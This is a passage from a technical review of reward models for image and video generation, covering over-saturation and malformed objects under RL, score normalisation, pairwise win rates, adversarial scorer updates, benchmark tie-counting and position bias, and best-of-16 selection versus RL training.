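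Training against HPSv2 produced vivid, over-saturated images. Training against the detector or ORM produced plain scenes built around easily recognised objects, with less variety and realism. Combining HPSv2 with the detector made training steadier, but the colours stayed too strong. Under every reward, the generator also produced malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

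The 202 pairs in which only one image had structural flaws help explain why no reward prevented this. The last column leaves out ties.

| Scorer | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 78% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 74% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 78% |

HPSv2 ranked so many pairs wrongly that training a generator against it can directly reward flaws. ORM usually gave both samples in a pair the same score, so training against it doesn't push the generator towards extra limbs, but it doesn't penalise them either as the generator learns to satisfy the prompt.

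Hong and colleagues' remedy is to add a reward from a generative judge. This reward, ArtifactReward, is the probability that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. They started with a simple question and about 200 labelled images, then used an automatic procedure to rewrite the question based on the judge's mistakes and keep the versions that best separated good images from flawed ones. The resulting instruction mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the judge to ignore deliberate artistic styles. ArtifactReward ranked 161 of the 202 pairs correctly and tied on only 2.

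The table shows how adding it changed the larger generator's results on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge. GPT-4o scored the images.

| Training reward | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward | Aesthetics | Aesthetics with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | Not applicable | 0.55 | Not applicable |
| HPSv2 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
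| ORM | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every case. The increase was largest with HPSv2, where ArtifactReward also removed more than half of the aesthetic gain. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower aesthetic scores to less exaggerated colour.

These scores don't fully support the claim that every reward made the images less realistic. ORM raised the realism score even without ArtifactReward, and all four rewards raised it for the smaller generator, from 0.36 to between 0.41 and 0.48. Either the training improved the images overall despite the new flaws, or GPT-4o failed to detect many of them. GPT-4o and ArtifactReward's judge are both VLMs, so they may fail to detect the same flaws. Human ratings would help settle this, but the benchmark results rely on automatic judges.

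### Colour, brightness and detail

Training on human choices does not inevitably cause over-saturation. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied inpainting, in which a generator fills in a masked part of an image. They found opposite biases in two preference models, HPSv2 and PickScore.

Shen and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of image pairs instead of scoring new images as training proceeds. For each masked image, the generator made 16 versions, and a reward model picked the best and worst. DPO then made the generator more likely to produce the best version and less likely to produce the worst. They repeated this with nine reward models and kept the other settings the same.

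HPSv2 favoured bright light, vivid colours and busy, detailed compositions, while PickScore favoured dim light, muted colours and simple compositions. Both are CLIP networks trained on human preferences between pairs of images, so the direction of the bias must depend on something else, such as who the annotators were and which images they saw.

The effect of a reward model's bias also depended on the generator. BrushNet already makes vivid images, and optimising it against HPSv2 made them unnaturally vivid. The same optimisation improved FLUX.1 Fill, whose images are plainer. GPT-4 scored the results on the benchmark BrushBench as follows.

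| Reward model used to choose the pairs | BrushNet | FLUX.1 Fill |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 79.39 | 83.94 |
| HPSv2 | 79.91 | 84.70 |
| PickScore | 82.73 | 84.19 |
| HPSv3 | 80.62 | 84.62 |
| UnifiedReward | 80.33 | 83.95 |
| VQAScore | 78.88 | 83.85 |
| Average ranking of all nine | 82.17 | 84.63 |

Averaging the rankings came second for both generators, probably because opposite biases partly cancel. But averaging can't remove a bias that most of the models share, and such biases may be common. When Shen and colleagues trained on more HPSv2-selected data, scores from ImageReward, PickScore and an aesthetic model improved, while GPT-4's scores eventually fell sharply. A rise in several preference scores is therefore weak evidence that a generator has improved.

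### How small differences become large updates

Some of the damage may come from how training uses the scores. When Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev against HPSv2 in *Pref-GRPO*, the images became severely over-saturated from about step 160, although the score kept rising. With UnifiedReward, the problem appeared later, and the images turned unnaturally dark.

They blame what they call an "illusory advantage". Images made from the same prompt often get nearly identical scores, but dividing by the group's standard deviation can give them the same advantages as widely spread scores:

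| Scores | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.71, 0.71, 0.72 | 0.007 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| 0.20, 0.71, 0.71, 1.22 | 0.361 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |

The division multiplies differences in the first group by about 141 and those in the second by less than 3. If the best image in the first group scored 0.01 above average because its colours were slightly richer, the generator would learn to make colours richer as strongly as it would learn to correct a serious mistake in the second group.

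HPSv2's scores varied less within each group than UnifiedReward's, and images from the generator trained against it deteriorated sooner, as expected under this explanation. But two reward models are too few to establish the pattern, and they differ in many other ways.

The size of the effect also depends on the implementation. *CANDOR* (2026) notes that Flow-GRPO's code divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, not of each group. If a batch contained only the two groups above, that standard deviation would be about 0.255, and the advantages would range from about −0.04 to 0.04 in the first group and from about −2 to 2 in the second. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation therefore protects against the occasional group with very close scores, but it does not help if the scorer gives close scores on every prompt, because the batch's standard deviation is then small too.

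### Win rates from pairwise comparisons

Wang and colleagues' method, Pref-GRPO, replaces the scores with win rates. A reasoning VLM, UnifiedReward-Think, compares the images in a group two at a time. The reward for image $i$ in a group of $G$ is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}(x_i \succ x_j)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the judge prefers image $i$ to image $j$ and 0 otherwise. In a group of eight, an image that wins six of its seven comparisons gets 0.86.

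Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev against each reward on the same 5,000 prompts. Their own benchmark, UniGenBench, has 600 prompts and uses Gemini-2.5-Pro to check whether an image meets specific requirements. Gemini's verdicts matched the majority vote of five annotators in 83% of 400 checks.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | Automatic aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 61.3 | 62.9 | 6.13 |
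| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 59.3 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward scores turned into win rates | 64.3 | 68.1 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 | 6.52 |

Training the generator with the pairwise judge rather than UnifiedReward's scores improved text in images by 12.7 points and logical reasoning by 12.0. Wang and colleagues report no over-saturation or darkening during prolonged training with the pairwise judge.

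The fourth row is a more direct test of the diagnosis because it keeps the scorer and changes only how training uses the scores. That change accounted for 0.7 points of the full method's 5.8-point gain on UniGenBench. Wang and colleagues say it also greatly reduced the darkening, and they call the switch to relative comparison the key stabilising factor. Their sample images support that claim for visual style, but most of the benchmark gain came from replacing the scorer.

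That gain may come from a better judge. *GenArena* (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-8B matched human choices between generated images 60.5% of the time when it compared the images directly, but only 49.1% when it scored each one separately.

Wang and colleagues also argue that win rates help because they vary more within a group than scores do. Greater variance can't help by itself, because Pref-GRPO divides the win rates by their standard deviation too. If the judge ranks four almost identical images consistently, their win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Four images of very different quality, if also ranked consistently, would get the same advantages.

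Win rates limit the effect of an extreme score. They also spread each image's reward over several verdicts, which reduces the effect of random errors. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the judge's verdicts at random, the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. A consistent bias is more dangerous. If the judge slightly prefers darker images, that preference can decide every close comparison, and the generator will still learn to make dark images.

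Comparing images in pairs takes longer than scoring them separately. With the judge running on four GPUs, computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3 for groups of eight, and 22 seconds instead of 5 for groups of 16. The number of requests implies that the judge compared each pair only once, so any bias towards the first or second image did not cancel out.

### When every image gets the same score

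A judge that scores in whole numbers can cause the opposite problem by hiding real differences between images. If it gives all four images for a prompt 7 out of 10, the generator learns nothing from that prompt, even if one image is clearly better.

If the scores are 7, 7, 7 and 8, the advantages are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73. If the judge could have given any of the four images either a 7 or an 8, chance determines whether the group produces no update or a large one. Coarse scores can therefore hide real differences in some groups and exaggerate noise in others.

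Ties also matter when the judge is only part of the reward. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on training language models to plan, proves that a judge's score adds no ranking information if it is constant within a group. If a judge gives every image for a prompt a 7 and a preference model supplies the rest of the reward, the preference model alone determines which images the generator learns from. The judge can't correct the preference model's bias on that prompt.

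Ties are more common on some images than on others. *IRPM* (2026) reports that its pointwise generative reward model gave both responses the same score in 8.2% of pairs on average. Sampling eight scores for each response and averaging them substantially reduced exact ties but required eight times as many judgements. UnifiedReward and ORM tied far more often on Hong and colleagues' pairs, where the main difference was a structural flaw. Expected scores avoid most exact ties without extra samples, but they can't reveal a flaw that the judge doesn't detect.

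Scores within a group can still differ after the average score levels off. *Stable-Layers* (2026) used scores from a VLM to train a model that separates an image into layers. The average reward rose from about 0.70 to 0.83 in the first 100 steps and then levelled off, but results kept improving on separate test images, where the number of bad layers per image fell from about 1.65 to 0.4 over the whole run. The generator could still learn because the scores within each group differed. Such differences are necessary for learning, but they don't show that the scores are right. This is one reason the variance figures for RewardDance are weak evidence against reward hacking.

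### Updating the scorer during training

A generator that learns to exploit a weakness in a fixed scorer can keep doing so for the rest of training. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-GRPO, which instead updates the scorer as the generator changes. The method uses reference images that Qwen-Image, a stronger generator, made for the same prompts.

In one version, Stable Diffusion 3 trains against PickScore while the software compares the average score of its images with that of the reference images. If the generator's average is higher, the software treats this as a sign of reward hacking and trains the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to minimise

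$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log R(x_{\text{ref}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1-R(x_{\text{gen}}))\big]$$

where $R$ is the scorer's output, $x_{\text{ref}}$ a reference image and $x_{\text{gen}}$ a generated one. The loss falls when reference images score closer to 1 and generated images closer to 0. If over-saturated colours had raised the generator's score, PickScore can learn to associate those colours with generated images and score them lower.

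A second version replaces PickScore with DINO, a vision network that was not trained on human preferences. A small layer added to DINO learns to tell reference images from generated ones, using features of the whole image and of random patches. The generator gets a higher reward when its images look more like the references.

Twelve expert evaluators compared the results on 100 prompts per reward setting, making 12,000 judgements in all. The table gives some of the win rates.

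| Reward in Adv-GRPO | Compared with | Aspect | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated PickScore | Flow-GRPO with fixed PickScore | Image quality | 70.0% |
| Updated PickScore | Original generator | Aesthetics | 72.6% |
| DINO | Original generator | Aesthetics | 72.4% |
| DINO | Flow-GRPO with fixed PickScore | Image quality | 93.5% |

The first comparison is the clearest evidence for updating a preference model. The two generators had almost the same PickScore, 22.78 with updates and 22.82 without, yet evaluators usually preferred the image quality of the one trained with updates. But Mao and colleagues acknowledge that even with updates, training against PickScore lowered image quality relative to the original generator. They also name over-saturation as one of PickScore's biases, whereas Shen and colleagues saw muted colours, so how a bias appears may depend on the generator and the training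 method.

The fixed-scorer baseline probably had no penalty for drifting from the original generator, since a separate run with the penalty reached a PickScore of only 21.84. Mao and colleagues say that a strong penalty held back learning and a weak one did not prevent hacking. They also report worse images with the penalty, but the table has no win rate for that comparison.

The reference images also introduce bias, because a scorer trained to recognise them may learn what Qwen-Image's pictures look like rather than what makes a picture good. Mao and colleagues use this effect deliberately in another experiment, where anime and science-fiction references moved the generator towards those styles. If the generator ever made better images than the references, the update could also penalise the improvement as if it were reward hacking.

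In human comparisons, the DINO version beat a generator fine-tuned directly on the reference images more than 70% of the time on both quality and aesthetics. The reference images therefore seem more useful for correcting a reward than as examples to imitate.

### Blind spots, normalisation and the training algorithm

Differences in what the scorers reward or overlook are the best explanation for the saturated colours with HPSv2, the dark images with UnifiedReward and the plain scenes with ORM. Malformed limbs appeared with both families of reward model because none of the scorers reliably penalised them. Changing how training uses the scores can slow these failures, but it can't add information that the scorer lacks.

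Other failures come from turning scores into advantages. This step can amplify small score differences from any scorer, including a judge that uses the probability of "yes". Ties are mainly a problem for judges, because scalar preference models rank images even when they can't reliably distinguish them.

The training algorithm can also damage images. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, argue that only a small part of each Flow-GRPO update raises the reward. The rest is random and shifts the images in ways the reward doesn't measure. They found that these shifts eventually produced visible artefacts.

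McAllister and colleagues' method makes two images from the same starting noise, with small random changes along the way, and moves the generator from the lower-scoring image towards the higher-scoring one. It weights each pair by the raw difference in reward, so a gap of 0.01 counts a hundredth as much as a gap of 1. They report faster learning and fewer artefacts than with Flow-GRPO. Some of the flaws that other studies attribute to reward models may therefore come from the training algorithm.

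Several studies have trained the same generator against both types of reward model, using the same training method. For each study, the table compares one preference model with one judge.

| Study | Generator | Measure | Preference model | Generative judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Janus-Pro-7B | Realism on WISE | HPSv2: 0.47 | ORM: 0.58 |
| Wang and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | HPSv2: 58.8 | UnifiedReward: 63.6 |
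| Kao and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | TIIF | HPSv3: 68.8 | Learned rubric: 71.6 |
| Shen and colleagues | BrushNet | GPT-4 score | PickScore: 82.7 | UnifiedReward: 80.3 |

The judge did better in the three RL studies, and the preference model did better in the inpainting study, which used DPO. Two of the RL studies measured how well images followed instructions, which suits a judge that checks images against the prompt. In Hong and colleagues' study, the ranking reversed for aesthetics, with HPSv2 scoring 0.65 and ORM 0.60. VLMs also did most of the evaluation.

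The conditions were equal for the generators but not for the reward models. HPSv2 is a CLIP network from 2023, whereas UnifiedReward is a much larger VLM. Kao and colleagues compared more similar reward models, since HPSv3 also uses a VLM, but their judge uses a newer one. RewardDance came closest to isolating the effect of the output and found only a small difference, but its evaluators did not check for artefacts.

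There is also little evidence on how long each family can withstand optimisation. *DiT-Reward* (2026) compared HPSv3 with a preference model built on an image generator's network and trained on the same data. Reward hacking appeared around step 1,020 with both, so changing the network did not clearly delay it, but the two models had different biases. HPSv3, which is built on a VLM, seemed better at following instructions, while the other model seemed better at preserving structure. A matching experiment for judges would train the same VLM on the same human choices, once with an added scoring layer and once as a generative judge. It would then optimise a generator against each and have people identify when the images start to get worse.

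## How far the scores agree with people

Developers usually check a reward model's agreement with people on a benchmark, a fixed set of image pairs with a label for the better image in each. The resulting preference accuracy depends on how the benchmark's makers chose the pairs and counted ties. Benchmark pairs also differ from the images that matter most in best-of-N and RL, the ones the reward model scored highest.

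### Building a benchmark

*MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) contains pairs of images in which one is better for a reason people can verify. It has four parts, and human experts checked the pairs.

| Part | Source of the pairs | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | A VLM selected pairs from three public datasets | Prefer the image with the right objects, attributes, actions, positions or counts |
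| Safety | A generator drew a harmful prompt with and without its one or two most toxic words, or software painted over sexual content | Prefer the safe image |
| Quality | Software blurred a good image, or masked part of a person and redrew it badly | Prefer the undamaged image |
| Bias | Software varied the age, race, gender and other traits of a person shown with an occupation or field of study | Score all versions equally |

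Adding flaws to images avoids arguments about taste, but the flaws that software adds aren't necessarily the ones that generators produce. HPSv2.1 was right on 93.5% of MJ-Bench's quality pairs, leaving out ties, while HPSv2 was right on only 53% of Hong and colleagues' pairs with structural flaws. Blur probably explains more of this difference than the change of release does. MJ-Bench's quality score combines blurred pictures with malformed bodies, so a model can do well by penalising blur.

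The way ties are counted can also change a score greatly. In Chen and colleagues' results, GPT-4o scored 35.3% on safety when ties counted as mistakes and 100% when they were left out. It picked one image over the other in only about a third of the pairs, but was right on all of those. If a developer used it to choose the safer of two images, the choice would be random for the other two thirds.

Preference accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Suppose two reward models are each right on 80% of pairs, but one makes mistakes at random and the other makes them only by preferring stronger colours. Training against the second would steadily push a generator towards stronger colours.

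Overlap with training data can inflate accuracy too. Li and colleagues found that 326 of the 1,247 items in VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of written answers about images, overlapped with a public training set. Models trained on that set got 80% of the overlapping items right, compared with 60% to 64% for models not trained on it, but they had no lead on the other items.

### MJ-Bench's results in 2024

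The table gives results for some of the scorers Chen and colleagues tested. For alignment, safety and quality, the stricter count of ties comes before the slash. The bias column shows the share of portrait pairs that received nearly equal scores.

| Scorer | Alignment | Safety | Quality | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 58.8% / 64.6% | 37.2% / 42.2% | 83.8% / 89.6% | 31.0% |
| HPSv2.1 | 47.3% / 70.1% | 18.8% / 41.3% | 67.3% / 93.5% | 55.0% |
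| LLaVA-1.5-7B, open VLM | 22.0% / 50.8% | 24.8% / 50.2% | 12.4% / 51.6% | 83.7% |
| InternVL-Chat-v1.5, open VLM | 55.3% / 67.6% | 6.3% / 60.0% | 66.3% / 65.1% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o, proprietary VLM | 61.5% / 62.5% | 35.3% / 100.0% | 97.6% / 98.7% | 65.8% |
| Gemini Ultra, proprietary VLM | 67.2% / 69.0% | 13.1% / 95.1% | 55.7% / 96.7% | 55.6% |

The best small scoring models beat every open VLM on alignment and quality, under either count. Chen and colleagues suggest that the small models benefited from more training on matching images to text. VLMs did better than the small models on safety, although some open VLMs did badly. PickScore and HPSv2.1 preferred the harmful image in more than half of the safety pairs they could separate.

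The VLMs' advantage on bias is less convincing. LLaVA-1.5-7B had the best bias result of all the models, but it was close to chance on everything else. A scorer that gave every picture the same score would get a perfect bias result, even though it would be useless as a reward.

### Multimodal RewardBench 2

The VLMs in that comparison are more than two years old. Multimodal RewardBench 2, the source of many of the accuracy figures in earlier sections, provides a more recent comparison. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating an image from text, editing an image, producing text and images together, and reasoning. According to Li and colleagues, always giving the more common answer would score 53.2% on the image-generation pairs.

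| Scorer | Type | Accuracy on image generation |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | Scalar preference model | About 60% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, scoring one image at a time | Open judge | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Open judge | 64.1% |
| RubricRM | Open judge trained on preferences | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proprietary judge | 74.4% |

On this benchmark, the best open judges score well above HPSv3, the reverse of the order Chen and colleagues found. Better VLMs probably explain much of the change, since RubricRM's network is far newer than HPSv3's. Open judges also now outscore some older proprietary ones. Across all four tasks, Li and colleagues report 64.6% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 59.7% for GPT-4o.

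Li and colleagues also trained a small scalar layer for images without any human labels. They changed one detail in a prompt, such as a pizza to an apple, and generated an image from each version using the same starting noise. The layer learned to score the image that matched the original prompt higher. It reached about 56% accuracy on the image-generation pairs, compared with 52.7% when the worse image came from an unrelated prompt. Learning to detect planted errors transferred only slightly to choosing between ordinary generated images.

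### Image order and rating scales

A pairwise judge's verdict can depend on which image comes first. Chen and colleagues tested three open VLMs on the alignment pairs in both orders.

| VLM | Better image first | Better image second |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL-Chat-v1.5 | 75.8% | 34.8% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 31.1% | 73.0% |
| Idefics2-8B | 32.6% | 32.6% |

InternVL favoured the first image and Qwen-VL-Chat the second. InternVL's 55.3% for alignment in the earlier table is the average of its two results here, so it doesn't show this bias. For at least 41% of pairs, reversing the images changed whether InternVL was right. Idefics2 had the same low accuracy in both orders.

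Group-relative training can reduce the effect of position bias by comparing every new image with the same reference and always putting the new image in the same position. Any advantage from the position then applies to the whole group, and most of it cancels. This takes less compute than judging every pair in both orders.

The rating scale also affects accuracy. When Chen and colleagues had InternVL rate alignment from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, its accuracy was 27.6%, 75.8% and 35.3%. GPT-4o's accuracy varied much less, from 56.3% to 63.9% across the six scales they tried. Ties count as mistakes in these figures, so a coarse scale can lower accuracy just by producing more ties.

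Of the 15 VLMs in Chen and colleagues' table, 11 were less accurate with five verbal ratings, from "Extremely Poor" to "Outstanding", than with scores from 0 to 10. These 11 included all four proprietary models. Qwen-VL-Chat's accuracy rose from 31.1% to 55.5% with the verbal ratings, so the best scale seems to depend on the model. These results give only limited support to the paper's conclusion that VLMs generally judge better with words than with numbers.

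These tests all used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer judges may be more consistent. Reading the verdict from word probabilities would not by itself remove a bias toward one position.

### Malformed bodies

Some VLMs were also poor at recognising damaged pictures. Claude 3 Opus scored 11.9% on MJ-Bench's quality pairs with ties counted as mistakes and 70.4% with ties excluded, so it usually gave the damaged and undamaged images the same score. GPT-4o scored 97.6%, so not all VLMs had this weakness, even in 2024. But that score includes blurred images, so it does not show that GPT-4o can count fingers.

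Hong and colleagues' pairs are a better test of anatomy and other structural flaws. ORM, which judges only the match to the prompt, scored about three quarters of them as ties. ArtifactReward, which looks for artefacts, ranked about 80% correctly. A judge may therefore miss a malformed hand because it was asked only about the match to the prompt, not because the VLM can't detect it.

### Sixteen tries against one trained generator

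Benchmark accuracy doesn't measure how well a judge evaluates images that another model has already selected. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) tested this while comparing best-of-N with RL. It compared the best of 16 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a single image from the model's public Flow-GRPO version, which Liu and colleagues had trained on the GenEval reward.

The comparison used 398 prompts that the generator had not been trained on. They followed GenEval's templates, asking for objects with particular counts, colours or positions. Some prompts used harder combinations of objects that the GenEval detector recognises, and others used everyday objects that it doesn't.

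The picker for best-of-16 was InternVL3.5-8B. It received one yes/no question about whether the image showed the prompt, and the probability of "yes" was the score. Two automatic judges then decided whether each chosen image was correct:

- The detector judge found objects with OWLv2, an object detector, and checked their colours with CLIP.
- The VLM judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered separate questions about the contents of the image.

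Bhatnagar chose the main comparison before generating the test images and counted an image as correct only if both judges passed it. One image from the original generator was correct for 41.2% of prompts, best-of-16 for 58.8%, and one image from the trained generator for 68.0%. The 9.3-point gap between the trained generator and best-of-16 had a 95% interval of 5.7 to 12.8.

Best-of-16 scored 9.6 points below the trained generator with the detector judge alone and 2.0 points above it with the VLM judge alone, though the 2.0-point lead was within sampling error. Bhatnagar therefore asked people to judge 796 images, one best-of-16 choice and one image from the trained generator for every prompt, without knowing which generator had made each image. A second check used a new random draw of images. Negative differences in the table mean that the trained generator did better.

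| Judged by | Best-of-16, first check | Trained generator, first check | Difference, first check | Difference, second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 | −6.5 |
| Detector judge | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 | −10.3 |
| VLM judge | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| Both judges must pass | 58.0% | 68.1% | −10.1 | −10.1 |

People confirmed that the trained generator was ahead. The 95% intervals for the gap were 0.8 to 10.3 points in the first check and 2.0 to 11.1 in the second. In the first check, the detector judge's scores showed almost twice the gap that people saw, and the VLM judge's scores showed almost no gap.

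The human result is stronger than in many studies of reward models, but it depends on few people. Three people outside the project provided the labels, and two researchers made nearly all the labels in the human checks. The two researchers agreed on 98 of the 100 images they both labelled in the first check. Bhatnagar decided to run that check after seeing the automatic results, but planned the second check before drawing its images.

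The evidence that the VLM judge misjudged the gap is also stronger than the evidence that the detector judge did. In the second check, the VLM judge's result differed from people's by 10.1 points (interval 5.8 to 14.3). The detector judge's differed by 3.8 points, which could be due to chance.

### Where selection works

The gap varied greatly by type of prompt. In the first check, people put best-of-16 behind by 36.7 points on the 79 prompts that asked for a position, such as one object left of another. On the other 319 prompts, it was ahead by 2.2 points, which is within sampling error. The pattern was the same in the second check.

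For prompts about positions, a better picker can't make up for the difference between the original generator and the trained one, because the original often made no correct image. Labellers who looked through up to eight of its images found a correct one for only 51.9% of these prompts, while a single image from the trained generator was correct for 92.4%.

On the other prompts, the original generator made correct images more often, and the choice of picker had more effect. Over all prompts, at least one of 16 images passed both automatic judges 75.6% of the time, but the VLM picked such an image only 58.8% of the time, and PickScore 46.5%. Both of these tests measured prompt faithfulness, not the overall appeal that PickScore was trained to predict.

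Best-of-16 also uses more compute for every prompt. Bhatnagar estimates that after about 134,000 prompts, the extra compute would equal 1,000 GPU-hours of RL training.

### Why a similar judge passes the picker's mistakes

Selection changes which mistakes reach the judge. Suppose a prompt asks for a mouse left of a bowl, and the generator makes 16 images:

- Two are correct.
- Twelve have the mouse missing or plainly on the wrong side, and the picker gives them low scores.
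- Two have the mouse inside the bowl. The picker fails to detect this error and scores them as highly as the correct images.

If the picker chooses at random among the four high-scoring images, it returns a wrong one half the time. Every wrong image it returns has the mouse inside the bowl, although only two of the original 14 wrong images did. A judge with the same blind spot would reject 12 of the 14 wrong images in the full set, or 86%, but none of the wrong images the picker returns.

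Bhatnagar's human labels fit this explanation. In the first check, the VLM judge passed 95.0% of the correct images from both sources. It passed 34.7% of the wrong images from best-of-16 and 18.8% of those from the trained generator. If it had passed wrong best-of-16 images at the lower rate, best-of-16 would have scored about 72.4% instead of 77.1%, leaving a gap of about 4 points.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the two generators may also make different kinds of mistakes. A cleaner test would compare the picker's wrong choices with random wrong images from the same generator.

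VLMs from different families seem to share these blind spots. InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B both contain a Qwen3 language model, but Bhatnagar found that a VLM judge from another family, and one about four times as large, passed the wrong choices in much the same way. Using a different VLM as the judge is therefore not enough to make an evaluation independent.

The detector judge made a different mistake. It passed 89.7% of the correct images from the trained generator but only 78.9% of those from best-of-16, so it made best-of-16 look worse than it was. Most of the difference came from prompts with colours. The judge used the same CLIP colour classifier as the GenEval reward, and RL had trained the generator to score well on that classifier. The shared classifier can't be the whole cause, because the difference remained when Bhatnagar replaced it.

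Requiring both judges to pass an image kept wrong images out but did not remove the detector's bias among correct ones. Bhatnagar recommends using a judge that differs in kind from both the reward and the picker, or having people check the selected images. The same caution applies to studies that train a generator against one VLM and evaluate it with another, since RL also searches for images that the reward model scores highly.

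### Benchmark accuracy and usefulness

A benchmark is most useful to a developer if reward models that score higher on it also select better images or train better generators. Chen and colleagues tested this by using DPO to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 with feedback from six judges. People then ranked the resulting generators' images on 100 prompts for each part of the benchmark.

People ranked the generator trained with HPSv2.1 best on average for alignment. HPSv2.1 had the highest alignment accuracy of the six judges when ties were left out and the lowest when ties were counted as mistakes. With ties left out, the rank correlation between accuracy and the human ranking works out to 0.31 for alignment and 0.83 for safety. Six judges are too few to establish either relationship, but the alignment scores would have been a poor guide for choosing a judge.

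RationalRewards and Kao and colleagues' rubric showed the same mismatch. RationalRewards trained better generators than Qwen3-VL-32B, although the two were equally accurate. Kao and colleagues' rubric was less accurate than HPSv3 but more useful for teaching a generator to follow instructions. Accuracy is still somewhat informative, since the largest RewardDance judge was both the most accurate and the most useful in training.

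Li and colleagues examined the question most directly, though most of their evidence concerns captions and answers to questions about images. One test paired each caption with a copy containing one planted error, and every scorer preferred the original at least 93% of the time. But when their small scalar layers chose from 16 real candidates, the chosen captions were no more truthful than the VLM's default caption. Telling a caption from a damaged copy is easier than ranking several captions with different faults.

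Another layer was then trained on the VLM's own successes and failures. About 70% of the training pairs set a correct answer to a question against a wrong one. For the rest, a program labelled pairs of captions by checking for objects absent from the image. The captions the layer selected mentioned such objects less often than the default captions did, by 5.1 percentage points. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5%, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for two earlier layers that had not reduced these errors. Its training data resembled the choices it had to make in use more closely than the benchmark did. The same program labelled the caption pairs and measured the improvement, so the captions may not have become more accurate in other ways.

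Li and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on generated images. Qwen-Image made 12 images for each of 160 difficult prompts, and each scorer picked one of the 12 for each prompt. An OWLv2 detector checked objects, counts, colours and positions. A random choice passed 76.5% of the time, and a perfect picker would have passed 95.6% of the time.

| Picker | Change from a random choice, in points |
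|---|---|
| Layer on a 2-billion-parameter VLM, trained on altered captions | −6.5 |
| Layers trained on images with planted errors | +2.5 |
| CLIP | +3.0 |
| Layer on an 8-billion-parameter VLM, trained on the generator's checked outputs | +5.4 |

The best result's improvement over random choice had a 95% interval of 0.5 to 10.3 points, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The evidence for the 2.4-point lead over CLIP is weaker. Li and colleagues also trained a version of this layer on the 2-billion-parameter VLM. Of the two versions, the one that was better at picking was less accurate on Multimodal RewardBench 2.

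No people judged the images in the Qwen-Image experiment, and the detector that scored the choices had also labelled the best picker's training data. In Bhatnagar's results, a detector judge undercounted correct images from one source more than from another, which is a reason for caution here. The experiment is therefore evidence that training on a generator's own mistakes can raise the scores a particular detector gives, but it does not show that people would see the same improvement.

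Better selection also did not lead to better training. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-Image in seven ways, using DPO and related methods on 640 of its own images. None clearly changed its success rate on the difficult prompts, and choosing the training images with a scorer instead of at random made at most 2 points of difference. Each run lasted only 160 steps, so a longer run might still benefit from a better scorer.

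## Scoring video

A reward model for video has to judge everything that matters in a still image, as well as motion, consistency over time and physical plausibility. A clip can fail even if every frame looks good. For example, a dancer may hardly move, a shirt may change colour halfway through, or a cup may sink through a table.

A VLM reward model usually scores a small sample of a video's frames, because each extra frame adds computation and RL repeats that computation for every clip in every group. Memory also limits the choice of training method. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) notes that backpropagating gradients from a VLM through a modern video generator's decoder takes more memory than existing GPU setups offer, without special workarounds. The paper's reward model, VideoReward, became a common baseline for later work, which often calls it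 VideoAlign after the project.

### Faults between the sampled frames

VideoReward samples two frames a second, or about ten from a five-second clip. If a hand vanishes for 0.2 seconds, there is only a 40% chance that a sampled frame shows the fault. Sampling can also hide a stutter completely. If a five-second clip contains only ten different frames, each held for half a second, a viewer would see the jumps, but ten evenly spaced samples can all be different, just as they would be from a smooth clip.

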